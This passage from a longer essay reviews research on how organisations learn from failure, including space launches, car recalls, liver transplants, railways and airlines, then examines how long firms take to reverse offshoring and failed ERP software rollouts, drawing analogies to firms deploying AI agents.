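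They define learning as improvement on an organisation's own earlier record, so an organisation that has just failed is not necessarily a safer choice for the next launch than one that has just succeeded. strategy+business makes this less clear by reporting that organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail than those that had not.

Two American space shuttle flights illustrate why organizations might learn so little from success. In 2002 insulation broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. The next year insulation broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Desai explained in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn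 more from failure than success* (2010) that NASA regarded the Atlantis flight as a success.

Launch failure rates have not fallen as much as they should have if launch organisations learn so well from failure. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* counts 419 failures and 4,517 successes up to the end of 2008, a failure rate of 8.5%. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate above 5% and reports that it has not improved significantly in fifty years. Individual organisations may still have learned, since new companies and new rockets keep entering the count and may fail in the old ways. But the lack of improvement suggests that experienced organisations' lessons did not carry over well to newcomers. The same could happen with AI agents if new firms and new models keep arriving.

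### Voluntary and forced recalls

Evidence from the car industry gives some support to leaving correction to firms. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, used data on every recall from 1966 to 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. Voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of the difference to shallower learning after forced recalls, perhaps because a carmaker under orders does only what the order requires. The effect also differed between carmakers with broad and narrow product ranges.

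Another possible explanation is that early voluntary recalls leave the regulator less to order, so a carmaker's forced recalls can fall even if its cars are no safer. Voluntary recalls are also not entirely free choices. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) found that news coverage influenced voluntary recalls, but only severe ones, and had no such effect on forced recalls, so the two groups arise in different circumstances. A carmaker may also recall a car partly because it expects the regulator to order a recall otherwise, in which case regulation deserves some credit for voluntary recalls too.

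Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of learning, since a firm may issue fewer because its products have improved or because it has become less willing to admit faults. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food recalls, reports that earlier findings were mixed on whether experience reduces later recalls.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all failures alike. Gopesh Anand and Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee's *Learning from failures* (2024) separates slip-ups, where people fail to do something they know how to do, from knowledge gaps, where they don't know they are making a mistake. Gaskell reports in *How We Learn From Failure Defines Innovation* that firms learned more from design failures, which came mostly from knowledge gaps, than from process failures, which came mostly from slip-ups. Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau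 that a culture of innovation encourages firms to look for root causes instead of applying "Band-Aid" solutions.

On this evidence, a firm should learn more from a failure caused by a knowledge gap, such as not knowing that its agent never looked at delivery records, than from a slip-up, such as an employee approving the agent's payment without reading it. That holds only if somebody investigates the failure instead of just reprimanding the employee.

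### How a regression can find learning in random data

Many studies of learning from failure use some version of this equation for an organisation's attempt number t:

Failure(t) = α + β₁ × (successes so far) + β₂ × (failures so far) + error

Failure(t) is 1 if the attempt fails and 0 if it succeeds. If β₂ is negative, each past failure is associated with a lower chance of failing now, which researchers usually interpret as learning. Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder (2017) show in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that β₂ tends to be negative even when nobody has learned anything.

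Suppose a workshop makes twelve attempts at a difficult casting, and every fourth one fails. The workshop never gets better or worse. The table groups the attempts by the number of earlier failures.

| Failures so far | Attempts | Results in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | success, success, success, failure |
| 1 | 5 to 8 | success, success, success, failure |
| 2 | 9 to 12 | success, success, success, failure |

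In each row the failure comes last, after the successes, because a failure raises the count and so starts a new row. Fitting the equation to these twelve attempts gives β₁ = +0.3 and β₂ = −0.9. Taken literally, each success makes the next failure 30 percentage points more likely and each failure makes it 90 points less likely, even though the workshop failed one time in four throughout.

Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope. The example spaces failures evenly only to keep the arithmetic simple. Failures at random intervals produce rows of different lengths, but each row still ends with a failure, except perhaps the last, which may contain only successes. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by counting attempts instead of successes, because successes are attempts minus failures. Using the organisation's age did not remove it either.

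A second problem affects the test of whether a result could be due to chance. The usual test works if the effects of past luck eventually fade. But a lucky or unlucky streak permanently changes a running total of failures, so the total can drift further and further from its expected path. Econometricians call this a unit root. The ordinary threshold for statistical significance then no longer applies. Bennett and Snyder compare using it anyway to checking whether water is boiling with a Fahrenheit thermometer and a Celsius chart.

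To see how much this mattered, they generated a series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. For one such series, which contained six failures, the equation gave β₂ = −0.031, which was significant at the 5% level under the usual test. They then repeated the exercise with 1,000 random series. The coefficient should have been significant in 5% of them, but it was significant in closer to half. Using longer series did not fix the problem.

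### Deaths after liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder next tried the equation on real liver transplants in American hospitals, which record the date of every transplant and of any later death. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day, which happened in just over 1% of cases. They first used 41,704 transplants at 99 centres that had opened in 1989 or later. Each earlier death at a centre was associated with a 0.17-point drop in the risk to later patients, and the result was highly statistically significant.

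Bennett and Snyder then ran the same analysis with random outcomes in place of the real ones. The apparent benefit of each earlier death was now 0.35 points, about twice the 0.17 found with the real outcomes, even though there was no learning to find. They conclude only that the first result cannot distinguish learning from the mathematical problems. But if the analysis produces 0.35 without any learning, 0.17 is hardly evidence of learning.

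Their alternative is a sliding window, which counts only failures in the last few attempts and leaves out successes. They tested it on simulated data before using it. When the data contained no learning, the average estimate was zero. When they made each failure in the last five attempts reduce the risk by one percentage point, the average estimate was one point.

In data on about 111,600 real transplants, the risk was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points higher when the patient in the previous operation had died within a day, whereas learning would have lowered it. The estimate is imprecise, and it may reflect a temporary problem at the hospital, such as a tired team. When Bennett and Snyder looked at the ten previous operations, deaths in any but the most recent operation made no clear difference, and they found no direct evidence of learning.

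This test could miss slow learning. The average gap between transplants at a centre was about nine days, so ten operations usually cover only about three months. A hospital that took six months to investigate a death and retrain its surgeons would appear to have learned nothing. The hypothetical shoe retailer in the first section would also fail the test, because it took 39 weeks to correct its refund agent. The transplant data are therefore better evidence against quick learning than against learning in general.

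### Which findings survive

Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the earlier studies and do not claim to have refuted them. How much their criticism affects each study depends on what it counted. Madsen and Desai's launch study is probably the most affected. Bennett and Snyder list it as using cumulative successes and cumulative failures, and its main result, that only failures help, resembles what the equation produces from random data. Madsen and Desai gave older launches less weight, which should reduce the problem, but their estimate of forgetting after failures is so low that the weighted count would still behave much like a running total. Rocket makers probably learn something from failures that they investigate for months, but the regression is a poor guide to how much.

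The airline study holds up better. Bennett and Snyder include it in their list because it combines past accidents with the airline's age. But Haunschild and Sullivan's reported results use only the previous three years of events, close to the sliding window that Bennett and Snyder recommend. The study's main finding also concerns the variety of causes rather than the running total of accidents. It is the best evidence here that some firms learn from their own failures, although it is not experimental proof, because accidents are not randomly assigned to airlines.

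The railway and recall studies are harder to judge. Baum and Dahlin used logarithms of cumulative experience, so their estimates of what railways learned from their own accidents need the same caution. Their comparison between near-target and off-target railways may be sounder, but nobody can tell without rerunning the analysis. Haunschild and Rhee's result at least goes against the likely bias. They measured later forced recalls, so the induced slope should have exaggerated how much carmakers learned from earlier forced recalls, yet carmakers appeared to learn more from voluntary ones. The concern that carmakers may act before the regulator does still applies.

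The equation does not always give the same result. Staats and Gino (2013) used cumulative successes and failures to study heart surgeons and found that they did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. Controls and other details can evidently outweigh the bias.

Researchers who watch people at work tend to find less learning than those who analyse records. Bennett and Snyder quote Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who studied nurses and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the daily problems their workers met. Edmondson also asked executives how many of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy, and they usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame have good reason not to report failures, and an organisation cannot learn from failures that nobody reports.

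Bennett and Snyder admit that the right statistical method is not obvious. Among other things, they suggest comparing organisations with a particular practice to those without it, to see which improve more after a failure. For AI agents, researchers could compare firms that regularly audit their agents' decisions with firms that wait for complaints. This comparison would also be more useful to managers than an average for all firms.

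### Learning through investigators and regulators

Firms can learn from each other's failures in several ways. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, describe four pathways for learning from accidents:

- A firm analyses its own accidents.
- It imitates what other firms did after theirs.
- It adopts recommendations from an outside agency that has investigated a particular accident.
- It follows new rules that regulators wrote after an agency found a pattern across many accidents.

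Dahlin and Baum studied American freight railways from 1975 to 2001, the same period as in their earlier paper. Railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and more from outside recommendations than from analyses. Much of what they learned from others came through recommendations and regulation. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

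The induced slope does not easily explain this result, because it ties a railway's record to its own past failures, not to those of other railways. Time is a bigger concern, because other railways' accidents accumulate over the same years that tracks, trains and rules improve, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

If Dahlin and Baum are right, their finding weakens the claim that markets correct mistakes without help, because rivals see a failure and hold off. On the railways, an agency found and published the cause, and sometimes a regulator required everyone to act. Firms did learn from others' accidents, but part of the improvement was imposed on them.

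A firm may ignore even a specific warning from another firm in the same position if nobody presses it to act. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995. Air France had not made them. Haunschild and Sullivan mention the case as an example of how unevenly airlines learn, even under the same regulations.

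Ji-Yub Kim and Anne Miner's *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (2007) examines American commercial banks. An industry that hears only about failures misses some of the most informative cases, because a bank that nearly fails is still there afterwards, and its managers can explain what went wrong and how they recovered. When a bank closes, its managers leave and outsiders have to reconstruct the causes.

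### How long lessons last

A firm may not retain what it has learned. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* lists the events that could count as a serious error: a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve a new drug, or a drug's label gained a prominent warning.

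After a serious error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues interpret this as a move from innovation towards safety. The extra caution then declined, which left room for later errors. The researchers attribute the decline to staff turnover, reorganisation, new leaders, pressure from investors and long periods without trouble. Polidoro says no company in the sample kept a sharp focus on safety while also excelling at other goals.

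The pattern is plausible, but patents and trials are only indirect signs of what a company has learned. A company that has just lost an important drug may cut research because it has less money, and it may run more trials because the regulator wants them. Eight years is also a short time to observe repeated cycles. In Liu and Triantis's simulation, which draws on this study, how long a company takes to respond to a serious error affects the cycles that follow.

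Two of the studies above indicate how fast lessons fade. According to strategy+business, launch organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stay constant, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in less than eight months. Haunschild and Sullivan did not estimate a rate, but they tried several ways of giving less weight to older events, and the version in the last column fitted best.

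| Age of the event | Kept from a launch failure | Kept from a launch success | Weight given to an airline event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 34% | 100% |
| 2 years | 79% | 12% | 67% |
| 3 years | 70% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 years | 56% | under 1% | 0% |

None of these figures is precise. Bennett and Snyder's critique may undermine the model behind the launch estimates. The 34% is especially hard to interpret because it is a rate of forgetting lessons from successes, and Madsen and Desai could not detect any learning from successes. In the airline data, other weightings gave similar results for the variety of causes, so the best-fitting one gives only a rough estimate of how long events mattered.

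The figures suggest that lessons from serious failures last for years, but perhaps not for decades. Airlines and launch organisations have engineers who stay for a long time, and they keep detailed written reports on what went wrong. An ordinary office that automates its invoices may have neither, and I see no reason to expect its lessons to last longer.

### What airlines have and most offices lack

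Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet review research in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* and group the conditions for learning under the three headings in their title. American airlines do well on all three. They have the motivation because a crash is terrible for business. They have the opportunity because the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates accidents and publishes the causes. They have the ability because they employ specialists who can use the findings.

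Airlines can also learn from smaller events. Between 1986 and 1996, the nine largest each averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, or about six incidents for every accident. Airlines also report how often they fly, so researchers can tell whether a fall in accidents means safer flying or fewer flights.

Even in aviation, where accidents are hard to conceal, airlines reported incidents inconsistently until the Federal Aviation Administration introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984. The number of reported incidents then rose substantially. People may still hide errors when reporting is compulsory. *No Firm Is an Island*, a 2017 paper on the role of outside bodies in learning from failure, cites a government investigation into an alleged cover-up of operational errors by air traffic controllers in the Dallas–Fort Worth area.

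Most firms that automate office work have none of these systems for learning from failures. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain or just shop elsewhere. Usually no outside investigator looks for the cause, and other retailers have no public database where they can learn about the failure. The firm may not have agreed on what counts as an error, and until it does, it cannot calculate an error rate. It can also blame the employee who was supposed to check the agent's work, much as airlines tend to blame the pilot.

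Good results can also hide bad procedures. *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2020) explains that Dahlin and her co-authors separate whether a process was correct from whether it turned out well. An agent that pays 1,000 genuine invoices without checking any of them has followed a bad process with a good outcome. NASA made much the same mistake when it treated the damaged Atlantis flight as a success.

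Offices can measure common errors quickly, because an agent may handle more cases in a week than a rocket company makes launches in its history. They can also store every decision, review old cases and test a repair on them before using it. These advantages matter most for frequent errors that somebody can recognise from the records. For rare or hidden failures, a firm would need a system like the airlines', starting with a rule that staff report near misses and an investigator from outside the automation project.

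## How long firms take to bring offshored work back

A premature deployment of AI agents is more likely to lose money gradually than to fail visibly on a known date, as an aircraft does in an accident. A closer comparison may be offshoring, which means moving work to another country, often one with lower wages. A firm that offshores sees the saving in its first payroll. The losses come later and in other departments, through defective goods, late deliveries, larger safety stocks and managers' travel, and they aren't totalled in any one place. Researchers call these the hidden costs of offshoring. Some firms later bring the work home, which is known as backshoring, so there is also a long record of reversals.

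*Zusammenhang von Industrie 4.0 und Rückverlagerungen ausländischer Produktionsaktivitäten nach Deutschland* (Kinkel, 2019), a report on digital production and backshoring, describes a period of euphoria between the mid-1990s and 2004, when many German manufacturers moved production to Eastern Europe. They often compared hourly wages and little else. Managers told each other that an hour's work in Poland cost one euro and that everybody else was already going, which is much like the herding described earlier. They underestimated how long a new plant would take to reach the intended quality and how much support it would need from head office.

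American firms had similar trouble with offshore drug plants. They hoped the plants would be cheaper copies of their American ones, but the quality risk was higher offshore, according to research by John Gray, Michael Leiblein and Aleda Roth summarised in Ohio State's *Assessing The Quality Risk of Offshore Manufacturing*. In *From Offshoring to Reshoring*, Fraseur and Rasheed attribute the return of manufacturing to the United States partly to growing awareness of offshoring's hidden costs and partly to its shrinking cost advantages.

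Offshoring, like other older cases, is a better guide to how long managers take to decide than to how long they take to carry out the decision, because a firm can switch off an AI agent much faster than it can move a factory.

### How many firms come back

The most cited figure comes from a study of 1,663 German manufacturers, *Drivers and antecedents of manufacturing offshoring and backshoring* (Kinkel and Maloca, 2009), which found one backshoring within four years for every four to six offshorings. Firms came back mainly because the foreign site lacked flexibility or had quality problems. Kinkel and Maloca also looked closely at 39 companies and concluded that some had paid too little attention to such factors when choosing a location.

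The backshoring rate reported for Europe is lower, mostly because it is a share of all firms rather than of those that had offshored. *Backshoring of Production Activities in European Manufacturing* (Dachs and Zanker, 2014) uses a survey of more than 3,000 manufacturers in eleven countries. Between 2010 and mid-2012, 4% of all firms moved production home. In the decade before, 17% had offshored. If every return had come from that 17%, a little under a quarter of them would have brought production back in two and a half years. The true share must be lower, because some firms brought back work they had offshored earlier or had acquired abroad through a merger. The bulletin's conclusion describes the 4% as a share of the firms that had offshored, which contradicts its own results. A later journal article with almost the same title, *Backshoring of production activities in European manufacturing*,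 also puts the share at around 4% of all firms.

The choice of denominator also affects how small firms appear to compare with larger ones. Dachs and Zanker found that 1.3% of firms with 20 to 50 employees had backshored, compared with 9% of those with 150 to 249. But small firms offshore less, so they have less to bring back. Among firms that brought work back, the small ones did so sooner, as the studies of length of stay below show.

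### From a ratio to a length of stay

The German ratio gives a rough estimate of how long operations stay abroad. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that an operation still abroad returns. If h is constant, the share still abroad after t years is e^(−ht). If one in five has returned after four years, then e^(−4h) = 0.8, so h = −ln(0.8)/4, or about 5.6% a year. At that rate, half the operations will have returned after ln(2)/h, or about 12.4 years.

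| Returned within four years | Hazard per year | Median stay |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | 7.2% | 9.6 years |
| One in five | 5.6% | 12.4 years |
| One in six | 4.6% | 15.2 years |

These figures are rough, first because the German number is a ratio of returns to departures, whereas a true hazard rate requires following each operation until it ends. The ratio can change with the number of departures, even if firms already abroad behave exactly as before. *Changing patterns of production relocation and backshoring activities*, a conference paper on 1,484 German manufacturers, gives an example. Between mid-2004 and mid-2006, 15% of firms offshored production and 2.4% brought some back, or about one return for every six departures. Between 2007 and mid-2009, during the financial crisis, 9% offshored and 2.8% brought production back, or about one for every three.

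The formula gives a median stay abroad of 6.8 years for "one in three", less than half the 15.2 years for "one in six". But the share of firms returning had hardly changed, and most of the difference came from firms that had decided not to offshore work.

The assumption of a constant hazard may be an even bigger problem. Suppose that 20 of every 100 offshored operations are mistakes, which firms reverse within four years, and the other 80 work well and never come back. One in five has then returned after four years, as in the middle row of the table, but the median stay is not 12.4 years, because more than half the operations stay abroad for good. A long median stay is therefore compatible with firms correcting their mistakes fairly quickly.

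### Studies that include only firms that returned

Ancarani, Di Mauro and colleagues (2015), in *Prior to reshoring*, directly measured how long 249 American and European manufacturing ventures stayed offshore before returning to the home country or region. Stays were shorter for small firms, for European firms and for operations in Asia. Among the motives for returning, quality problems were the most important in shortening stays.

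Nine years later, Ancarani, Ardito and colleagues, in *Back-shoring vs. Offshoring*, examined 301 cases in which American firms had brought production home between 2009 and 2019. Production had stayed abroad for an average of 12.1 years, with a standard deviation of 13.3 and a maximum of 104. (The table omits the unit, but years is the only sensible reading.) A few very long stays evidently raise the average, so the typical firm in the sample probably brought production back well before its twelfth year abroad.

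The average is close to the 12.4 years in the table above, but mostly by coincidence, because one figure is a median for all offshored operations and the other is a mean for those that ended. The mean is subject to censoring, a problem that arises when some cases have not yet ended or when researchers have collected only the ended ones.

For example, suppose 100 firms offshore in the same year and the annual hazard of returning is 5.6%. Once all of them have returned, their average stay will be about 18 years. After ten years, 43 have returned and 57 are still abroad. A researcher who collects only the returns will report an average stay of 4.5 years, a quarter of the true figure.

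The remedy is to include the 57 firms still abroad and record that each has stayed at least ten years. Together the 100 firms have spent about 765 years abroad (43 × 4.5 + 57 × 10), and dividing 43 returns by 765 years gives the correct hazard of 5.6% a year. Ancarani and colleagues could not do this because, as they acknowledge, their sample contains only firms that had come back.

The way they found the cases may have the opposite effect and make the average stay look too long. They began with more than 2,000 records that the Reshoring Initiative, an American group that promotes the return of manufacturing, had gathered from newspapers, trade magazines and company websites. Checking left 455 usable cases, and they dropped 154 of those because they could not establish the exact length of stay. Companies are happy to announce that they are bringing jobs home, but Kinkel reports that German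 firms disliked publicising returns they regarded as failures. If American firms are similar, the sample may have too few quick returns after a failure. The data don't show which bias is larger.

The sample is better suited to comparing returning firms with each other. Ancarani and colleagues did this with a Cox model, a standard method for comparing hazard rates without assuming that they stay constant over time. Here the hazard is the rate at which firms still abroad return. It was 75% higher for firms with fewer than 500 employees, 46% higher for firms that gave quality as a reason for returning, and 48% higher for those that wanted more flexible production. When the researchers added patents to the model, the figure rose to 83% for small firms and fell to 40% for quality. If the hazard were constant, a 46% higher hazard would make the stay abroad about a third shorter (1/1.46 = 0.68),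 not 46% shorter.

The result suggests that, among firms that brought work back, those complaining of quality problems returned sooner. This may be because defects are easier to notice and trace to the foreign plant than, say, a gradual rise in coordination costs. The result does not show that quality problems make a firm 46% more likely to correct its mistake, because the researchers know about these problems only from firms that mentioned them on their return. A firm that has put up with defective goods for fifteen years and is still abroad does not appear in the data.

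### Business services

Offshored office work is a closer match for AI agents than offshored factory work. *The reshoring of business services* (Albertoni, Elia and colleagues, 2017) used surveys from 2005 to 2011 in which managers described work their firms had moved abroad, such as software development and administration. Firms planned to relocate some or all of the work within three years in 157 of 1,526 projects, or about 10%. These were plans, not completed moves, and some were to move the work to another foreign country. If firms carried out every plan, they would relocate work from about 3.6% of the remaining projects each year, and at that rate the median project would stay in place for 19 years. Firms therefore do not appear to reverse offshoring faster for office work than for factory work, even though offices have no machinery to ship.

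Albertoni and colleagues also tested whether disappointment with offshoring led firms to relocate. Of the 454 projects with complete data, 47 had relocation plans. Managers rated on a five-point scale how much offshoring had improved efficiency, access to new markets and access to qualified staff. Each additional point of disappointment with market access was associated with about 60% higher odds of planning to relocate. Disappointment with efficiency had no significant effect, and the estimate leaned slightly towards lower odds.

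Firms that had offshored to save on labour were somewhat more likely to plan another move, apparently whether or not the first had disappointed them. This fits poorly with the view that firms withdraw when savings fail to appear. Albertoni and colleagues think such firms are keeping their original strategy and looking for a place that suits it better. A firm disappointed by an AI agent might similarly replace it with a cheaper one instead of bringing back staff.

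However, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. It recorded only 47 relocation plans, and the 95% range for each point of disappointment with efficiency runs from 41% lower odds of relocating to 35% higher. It also asked about the future of existing projects, so it missed the firms that corrected fastest, those so disappointed that they had already closed a project.

Firms were also more likely to plan to move services that were relatively independent of their other work, which fits the idea that the cost of reversal matters. An AI agent that handles a separate task, such as checking expense claims, may likewise be easier to withdraw than one that several departments rely on.

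### Regret and other reasons for returning

Kinkel draws on earlier German case research to distinguish firms that regretted a hasty move abroad from firms that were adapting to changed conditions, such as rising wages or a currency swing. A third group, more common since about 2010, brought work back as part of a new strategy, often after investing in automation at home.

Firms that regretted offshoring usually realised within about two to four years that the project would not pay, and then tried to wind it up quickly. In many cases the manager who had chosen to go abroad did not want to admit the mistake, so a successor started the return. This fits Levitt and March's view of new leaders and suggests that the delay depends partly on how long managers stay in their jobs. The two-to-four-year estimate comes from case studies, not a representative sample, and covers only firms that eventually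 admitted failure. It is still probably a better guide to how long firms take to correct a mistake than the twelve-year averages, which include decisions that were sound for a long time.

Surveys do not separate regret from other causes very well. Dachs and Zanker found that, among European firms that brought production back between 2010 and mid-2012, 65% gave quality as a reason and 56% flexibility, while only 11% gave labour costs. Quality problems suggest regret, since a careful firm might have foreseen them. But a firm could cite flexibility because the foreign plant had always been slow or because customers had begun to want smaller, more varied orders. *Benchmarking global production sourcing decisions*, a field study of leading manufacturers in 2014 and 2015, concluded that firms were bringing production back, but "not largely for corrective reasons".

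Changes in wages and exchange rates can also turn a good decision into a bad one. In the German surveys, the share of returning firms that named labour costs as a reason rose from 16% in 2004–06 to 33% in 2007–09, then fell to 6% in 2010–12. Managers' skill at forecasting wages is unlikely to have changed that much in so few years. *Changing patterns of production relocation and backshoring activities* suggests that wages in the destination countries had risen unexpectedly fast, although some firms had also assumed they would stay the same.

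Government policy makes American reshoring especially hard to interpret. According to Reshoring Initiative's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), government incentives were cited in just over half of the 1,412 cases announced in 2024, and tariffs in only 11. For 2025, the group projected that tariffs would be cited in 61 of 1,216 cases, or 5%, and incentives in roughly 400. It based the projection on the first quarter, so the tariff figure rests on about 15 actual announcements. The projection also left out tentative projects that depended on pending tariffs, and the group said that policy uncertainty was delaying others.

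About a third of the cases in 2024 were investments by foreign companies, which were not bringing work home. An American firm that returns because of a subsidy or tariff may have been right both to leave and to come back, so its return is weak evidence of how fast firms learn from their own losses. A count of announcements would still make it look as if many firms were correcting mistakes whenever a government raised tariffs.

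Firms can also respond to offshoring mistakes by moving less production abroad. The share of German manufacturers moving production abroad has fallen since 2003, and was about 9% between 2013 and mid-2015. Kinkel describes how firms replaced simple wage comparisons with calculations that included quality and the ability to respond to customers. If this was learning, it took German industry roughly a decade from the start of the enthusiasm for offshoring. But wage gaps shrank over the same years, so some firms may have kept production in Germany for that reason alone.

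### When staying abroad was the right decision

Many firms may have stayed abroad for years because offshoring saved them money. Suppose a manufacturer saves €1 million a year in wages and has hidden costs of €600,000 a year, when it expected €100,000. Its managers made a bad forecast, but the firm is still €400,000 a year better off. If the hidden costs were €1.1 million, the move would have been a mistake, and returning would save €100,000 a year. But if returning cost €2 million, the firm would need twenty years to recover the expense, so it might reasonably stay.

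Firms may also find new reasons to stay abroad. Ancarani and colleagues argue that a company attracted by low wages may later value what local engineers know. In their data, a firm's hazard of return was about 1% lower for each patent it had developed with an inventor in the host country. This may be partly because firms that stay longer have more time to file patents. But the argument is plausible, and it applies to automation too. For example, a firm that bought an AI agent to cut wage costs might keep it because it can work at night.

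Other firms fixed problems at the foreign operation instead of closing it. In the German survey covering 2010 to mid-2012, nearly half of all returns came from the Central and Eastern European countries that had joined the EU since 2004. In the next survey only 10% did, although these countries were still the most popular destination for offshoring. Kinkel infers that German firms had learned to manage quality and coordination there. The size of the fall is uncertain because the later survey included only 36 returning firms, so the 10% is about four firms. If Kinkel is right, a study that counts only returns will miss many problems that firms fixed abroad. For example, a plant that stayed abroad for twelve years may have had a serious quality problem that its managers noticed in the second year and fixed by the fourth.

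## Failed business-software rollouts

Offshoring can lose money for years before managers notice. A failed rollout of business software is harder to miss, because it starts on a known date and may stop deliveries within days. Failed rollouts are therefore useful for studying the part of the correction lag that comes after a firm has detected the problem.

Most of the evidence concerns enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs a firm's orders, stock, payroll and accounts in one system, replacing the separate programs firms used to have for each. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) describes how a single order can change production plans, stock levels and staff schedules, trigger a credit check and an invoice for the customer, and send orders for materials to suppliers. A typical installation at the time cost about $15 million and took 21 months.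 Consultants received about 60% of the money and the software company only 16%, because most of the work was fitting the software and the firm to each other.

Mistakes also spread through shared records. Rich-Con Steel, a family firm in Kansas City, installed a basic system in late 1996. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Too Much IT Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, clerks hurrying through a backlog forgot to close orders that had shipped, so the system still counted the steel as stock and the firm could not bill customers for it. The owners had to sell the firm in 1999, partly because of the rollout. Payroll also depends on shared records of attendance and jobs, and the accounts on every order and payment, so a faulty rollout can leave staff unpaid or the books unfinished. An AI agent with permission to change shared records could spread an error just as quickly.

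### What happens to the average firm

Hitt and colleagues matched the accounts of about 350 listed firms with the 1986 to 1998 American sales records of SAP, the company that dominated the ERP market. Productivity, measured as value added for given amounts of labour and capital, was 3.6% higher during the rollout than before it. It then dropped by 4.7%, to about 1% below its starting point. Neither change is statistically clear. The early gain may have come from parts of the system that firms had already switched on, or from cuts they made in preparation.

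Investors were more optimistic, valuing adopters about 13% more highly than similar firms without SAP, although the gap was under 3% among the very large firms whose computer spending Hitt and colleagues could take into account. A higher share price shows only that investors expected a good result. The data end too soon after most launches to show whether productivity recovered, and well-run firms may have been more likely to buy ERP.

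*Financial impacts of enterprise resource planning implementations* (Poston and Grabski, 2001) followed firms for three years after they adopted enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. The cost of goods sold, as a share of revenue, improved only in the third year, and overheads did not improve significantly in any year. Firms employed fewer people per dollar of revenue in all three years. But a related paper by Poston and Grabski, *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning Systems on Firm Performance*, compared adopters with similar firms a year after the rollout and found that the firms without ERP had cut staff by more. The software may therefore explain little of the reduction in staff.

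Even the rollouts that SAP advertised did not clearly raise profits. *Do SAP Successes Outperform Themselves and Their Competitors?* (Communications of the ACM) compares about 35 firms from SAP's own list of customer successes with their competitors, from three years before the rollout to three years after. The firms sold through their stock faster than before, and faster than competitors, but were no more profitable. However, the study assumed that every rollout ended a year after the firm announced its contract. If the average was really 21 months, many of the "after" figures include months of installation.

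### The early dip

When a firm's performance falls after launch, it has to decide whether the system is bad or just new. Markus, Axline and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from adopters' experiences with ERP*, studied 16 companies that adopted enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. Many had moderate to severe disruption when they switched it on. The problems had so many possible causes that managers found them hard to diagnose. Some companies got back to normal only by permanently employing more people and expecting less of them. Several came under strong pressure to remove the system, and some that kept it were very reluctant to upgrade it.

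Early results were a poor guide to later ones. One company installed only 15% of the functions it had planned, yet reported the inventory reduction it wanted. Another also cut its plans to meet its budget and schedule, but never got the business results it had hoped for. Markus and colleagues looked for companies with problems, and an ERP supplier sponsored the research, so their study cannot show how common these experiences are. But MIT Sloan Management Review describes temporary dips as common after rollouts of this kind.

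A simple calculation shows why an early dip in performance is hard to interpret. If one rollout in five is unsound, and performance falls early in all the unsound rollouts and 90% of the sound ones, a firm that sees a dip should raise its estimate that its system is unsound from 20% to only 22%. If 90% of unsound systems but only 10% of sound ones are still performing badly after a year, a firm still in trouble at that point should put the probability at 69%, but by then it has had a year of losses.

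Hitt and colleagues cite surveys in which benefits took an average of 31 months to begin. If firms counted from the start of the project, benefits began about ten months after a typical launch. A firm that judged its system a quarter after launch would often be judging too early. A manager who asks for more time may well be right, which makes escalation of commitment hard to recognise while it is happening. The same difficulty will arise with AI agents wherever staff need months to learn how to work with them. It should be smaller where a firm can run the agent and the old method side by side, which firms replacing their whole order system can seldom do.

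### A few projects go very badly wrong

Losses also fall unevenly across projects, which an average doesn't show. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that firms and American government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project came in on budget, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the budget because a small number of projects went far over. ERP projects did somewhat better, with a median cost of 0.9 times the budget and a mean of 1.3 times.

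About 11% of the projects cost more than twice their budget. Among these, the fitted curve implies that the share costing more than x times the budget is roughly

(x/2)^(−1.3).

At ten times the budget, the share is about 12%. The formula implies that half of the projects that reach twice their budget go on to exceed 3.4 times, and half of those that reach four times go on to exceed 6.8. A manager who sees that costs have doubled and assumes that the worst is over will therefore usually be wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a fault in one component sets off faults in the others connected to it, and they show in a computer simulation that such a process can produce the same pattern.

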